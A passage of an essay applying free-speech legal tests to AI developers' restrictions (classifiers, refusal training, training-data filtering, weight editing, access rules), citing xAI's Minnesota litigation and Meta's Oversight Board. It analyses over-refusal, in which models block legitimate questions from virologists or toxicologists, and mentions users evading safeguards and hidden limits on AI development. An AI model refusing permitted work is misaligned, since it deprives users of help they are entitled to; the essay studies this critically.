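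No court has yet resolved these arguments. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that on 4 September the trial court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long, and that the court didn't discuss whether xAI's claim was likely to succeed. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

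### The right to receive information

The right to receive information is the closest legal counterpart to what a blocked user loses. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The law burdened American readers, so the foreign authors' rights were not at issue. On the panel, Barthold made the same point using the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights but whose readers do. On this reasoning, users could have a right to a model's answers even if the model has no right to speak.

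Mark and Scher are more cautious. They write that somebody may hear a tree fall, but that doesn't make the crash speech. In their view, the listener's right applies only if there is speech to hear, so it can't settle whether a model's output is speech.

The right to receive information fits some losses better than others. A virologist who asks why a cell culture is failing wants information, but a penetration tester who tells an AI agent to probe a client's network wants a job done, which a court may treat as conduct. The right also restrains the government without forcing an unwilling company to provide information. A developer can borrow the idea that readers' losses count, but its users can't enforce the right against the developer.

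### Written rules and statistical boundaries

A judge can read a statute to determine what it forbids, but a classifier's boundary has no comparable text. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.60. If two virologists ask the same question in different words and their requests score 0.58 and 0.63, only the first gets an answer, and nothing in the company's policy explains why. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, but a classifier can leave users just as uncertain even though its threshold is exact.

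Courts can also uphold a broad law by reading it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Hansen*. Nobody can narrow a classifier by interpretation, so the developer has to retrain it or move the threshold, then measure the errors again, because either change could affect other requests.

These differences matter less if the assessor separates the policy from its enforcement. The developer can publish the categories it intends to block, and the assessor can judge that text much as a court judges a statute. The assessor can then test the classifier on a sample of requests, as the judge in *Pappert* relied on counts of blocked sites. With both checks, the assessor can tell whether a problem lies in the policy or in how accurately the classifier follows it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Probably Speech, Maybe Free* argues that probability already has serious, mostly hidden consequences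 for how people think about free speech, so counting errors may be less foreign to speech law than it seems.

Users can't know in advance whether a classifier will block a particular request, so prompt notice and a way to appeal matter more than they do under a clearly worded law.

### Removing one part

When one clause of a law is unconstitutional, a court can often strike it out and leave the rest in force. A developer may not be able to remove a single capability from a model's weights in the same way. If the target capability is entangled with ordinary virology, an assessor may find that the developer removed too much legitimate capability but have no narrower removal to recommend.

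Restrictions outside the weights are easier to apply or lift piece by piece. xAI told the Minnesota court that it could selectively disable the disputed image-editing feature, and the state cited this as evidence that its ban was narrow. A developer can likewise drop one category from a classifier or open one subject to verified users. Removable modules would give restrictions in the weights some of this flexibility, if they work in the largest models.

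Courts may strike down a whole statute if the rest can't work without the invalid part. By analogy, a developer that can't make a removal smaller has to justify all of it or give it up. The developer would have to justify it at the last step of *Oakes*, after showing that it tried to separate the harmful knowledge from the legitimate knowledge.

### Fear of punishment

Overbreadth doctrine exists partly because people censor themselves when they fear punishment. A blocked request is a different kind of injury, since the user gets no answer but usually faces no penalty. The overbreadth claim in *Pappert* failed partly because there was no deterrent effect. The doctrine applies even less to filtered training data, because leaving a document out of training gives users no reason to fear asking about it.

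A toxicologist who depends on one AI account for daily work might avoid a legitimate question about poisons for fear that it would look suspicious and get the account banned. xAI has gone further than bans and sued users whom it accuses of evading its safeguards to make sexual images. Those suits target serious abuse, but similar suits over suspicious biology questions could also deter researchers with legitimate questions. Verified access may also deter researchers, though less strongly. The Court in *Lamont* thought that having to ask officials for propaganda would deter readers, and some researchers may likewise hesitate to attach their legal names to questions about pathogens.

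A developer's logs don't include questions that people were afraid to ask. In the earlier example, a classifier blocked 10,000 legitimate requests and 95 harmful ones, a ratio of about 105 to 1. If fear of a ban stopped users from sending another 5,000 legitimate requests, the true ratio would be about 158 to 1. The developer could look for this effect by comparing how often people in one field ask sensitive questions before and after it announces a ban policy.

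Government orders can also frighten developers into blocking lawful requests that come close to what the law prohibits. Minnesota's law, for example, carries civil penalties of up to $500,000, according to Bot Mutiny. The overbreadth doctrine therefore fits a government mandate with heavy fines much better than it fits a company's own filter.

### Objecting in advance

Courts usually hear from two sides about something that has already happened, but a developer can remove a capability before release, when the people who will need it don't yet know it is missing. Even in Minnesota, xAI had almost three months after the law was signed before it took effect, and it lost in the trial court because it used that time badly. Biologists first encountered Fable 5's restrictions on the day the model came out.

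The users affected by a restriction may also have no one to represent them in the dispute. Minnesota argues that xAI can't represent users who want to make these images, because the company itself forbids them to. Whatever the argument's merits in court, the problem is real for capability removal. A developer will often agree with a restriction that a government wants, and then neither has much reason to defend the people who lose something by it, so an audit needs a critic who will defend them.

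Speech law has a stricter rule for some prior restraints, which are restrictions imposed before the speech occurs. Under the standard that Mark and Scher take from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a federal district court applied that reasoning to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material. The ban no longer served its purpose because people could get the information elsewhere, and a cyber restriction can become pointless for the same reason.

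Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for AI models would face a milder rule, provided it had safeguards such as clear standards and prompt decisions. They find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk to humanity's survival. The hydrogen bomb case differs because the weapon's destructive power was beyond dispute.

Any test that relies on evidence is hard to apply to catastrophic risks. A developer can count wrongful blocks within days but can't observe a pandemic that a restriction prevented. The tests could therefore push developers to lift restrictions that work. Outside pressure may have the opposite effect, since the public would blame a company whose model helped with an attack but might never learn that a block had delayed a vaccine. Uplift trials and informed forecasts help, but they can't show how often such rare events would occur.

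### Choosing which errors to make

Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that a platform as large as Facebook will always wrongly block some legitimate content and miss some harmful content, so it has to decide which mistake it prefers and be candid about its error rates. In March 2020, Facebook banned adverts for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. Its automated systems then obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for medical staff, while scammers' adverts still got through. During the pandemic, platforms accepted more wrongful removals because they judged that moderating too little would do more harm.

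This argument applies almost unchanged to a classifier, where moving the threshold trades missed harmful requests for wrongful blocks. But some errors are easier to undo than others. A platform can later take down a harmful post it missed, although people may have copied it, whereas a developer can't take back a dangerous protocol that a user has read. The developer can quickly unblock a virologist whom the classifier wrongly blocked, but it can't quickly add knowledge that it filtered out of the training data. The argument therefore supports a cautious threshold for a few very dangerous tasks more strongly than it supports broad filtering of training data.

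A virologist could object that choosing an error rate treats some people's losses as acceptable from the start. Measuring errors separately for each field partly answers this objection, because the developer must then defend the rate that virologists face. Douek later went further in an interview on STLR Conversations (2022), where she recommended regulating platforms in advance, as if they were bureaucratic agencies with duties of accountability and transparency. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a published response to her later work, disputes how she portrays earlier scholarship on moderation.

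Meta's Oversight Board has shown that a private company can submit to tests of necessity and proportionality. The Board takes these tests from human rights law, and Meta agreed to follow its decisions on individual posts. One of the Board's first cases, decided in January 2021, concerned an Instagram post from Brazil about breast cancer symptoms. An automated system had removed the post because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed such images for health awareness. Meta restored the post and said there was nothing left to decide, but the Board ruled anyway and recommended that Meta audit a representative sample of automated removals.

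An AI developer could adopt much the same arrangement for blocked requests. But the Board is a limited precedent because Meta consented to it and can reject its policy recommendations. The breast cancer case was also easy to judge, since the Board could look at the post and the company's rules. To review a block on virology questions, a similar body would need biologists and access to some dangerous material.

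### Rival standards

Cost-benefit analysis could replace the legal tests with a single calculation. The following figures are invented.

| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $10 million | $9 million |
| Cost to legitimate users | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Net benefit | $7 million | $8.5 million |

The broad filter passes the least restrictive means test because the narrow one prevents less harm. Cost-benefit analysis favours the narrow filter, since the broad one costs users another $2.5 million to prevent $1 million of harm. The last step of *Oakes* could also favour the narrow filter.

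Unlike cost-benefit analysis, the legal tests let an assessor compare two filters that remove the same danger without putting a price on an epidemic or on lost research. The tests also draw attention to losses that fall on a small group. If the broad filter's entire $3 million cost fell on 200 virologists, each would lose $15,000, but the total would be the same as if millions of users had each lost a few cents. Cost-benefit analysis works best in the final balancing step, after the developer has looked for a narrower measure.

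Product-safety law starts from the opposite concern. In many American states, a person injured by a product's design must show that the maker could have used a reasonable, safer alternative. Courts can consider the usefulness a safer design would sacrifice, so a carmaker doesn't have to limit its cars to 20 miles an hour. According to the Minnesota Attorney General, the court in *Garcia* concluded that a chatbot app could be a product for these purposes.

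Product liability law could compensate victims and give developers a reason to test their models, but it does much less for people who lose legitimate capabilities. The family of someone killed with a model's help may sue, while a virologist whose legitimate question a model refuses to answer usually has no injury that the law recognises. A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to block too much. FIRE warns that plaintiffs could also use such suits to force developers to remove ideas the plaintiffs dislike.

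The simplest alternative is to let developers decide and let dissatisfied customers leave. Anthropic reversed its hidden limits on AI development about a day after the release and narrowed its biology block within two months, both without a court order. Public criticism and the risk of losing customers can bring about changes faster than a formal audit.

But customers can't respond to restrictions they don't know about. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes online platforms that block or degrade access for AI agents, often secretly, under terms that give the platforms almost unlimited discretion. A small profession may also bring in too little revenue to influence a large developer. And the victims of an attack need not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker, so competition can reward the developer with the weakest safeguards. Competition is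 more useful as evidence of whether substitutes are available. If blocked users can easily switch to an equally capable model, the restriction does them little harm, but it probably doesn't stop wrongdoers either.

### Which tests transfer

The ratings below are judgements about measures that developers adopt voluntarily. If a government ordered one of these measures, courts might apply the tests as law, and overbreadth doctrine would fit better where developers feared penalties.

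| Intervention | Narrow tailoring | Least restrictive means | Overbreadth | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Partly: a narrower filter may not separate entangled knowledge | Partly: each alternative needs its own trained model | Badly: it blocks no requests and threatens nobody | Well: an assessor can weigh a loss that no narrower filter avoids |
| Altering weights | Partly: entanglement can make a smaller removal impossible | Well: a developer can try several methods on one model | Badly: it blocks no requests and threatens nobody | Well: the original model shows what users lost |
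| Refusal training | Partly: refusals can spread to ordinary questions | Partly: results depend heavily on how users word requests | Partly: testers can count refusals, but users face no penalty | Well: testers can compare refused requests of both kinds |
| Classifiers | Well: a developer can adjust categories and thresholds | Well: a developer can test alternatives on the same requests | Partly: the ratio fits, but deterrence is weak without account bans | Well: a developer can estimate both kinds of error |
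| Access rules | Well: a developer can open one task to one group | Partly: tests may miss stolen accounts and false identities | Well: identity checks and bans can deter legitimate users | Partly: people who never apply leave little evidence of their loss |
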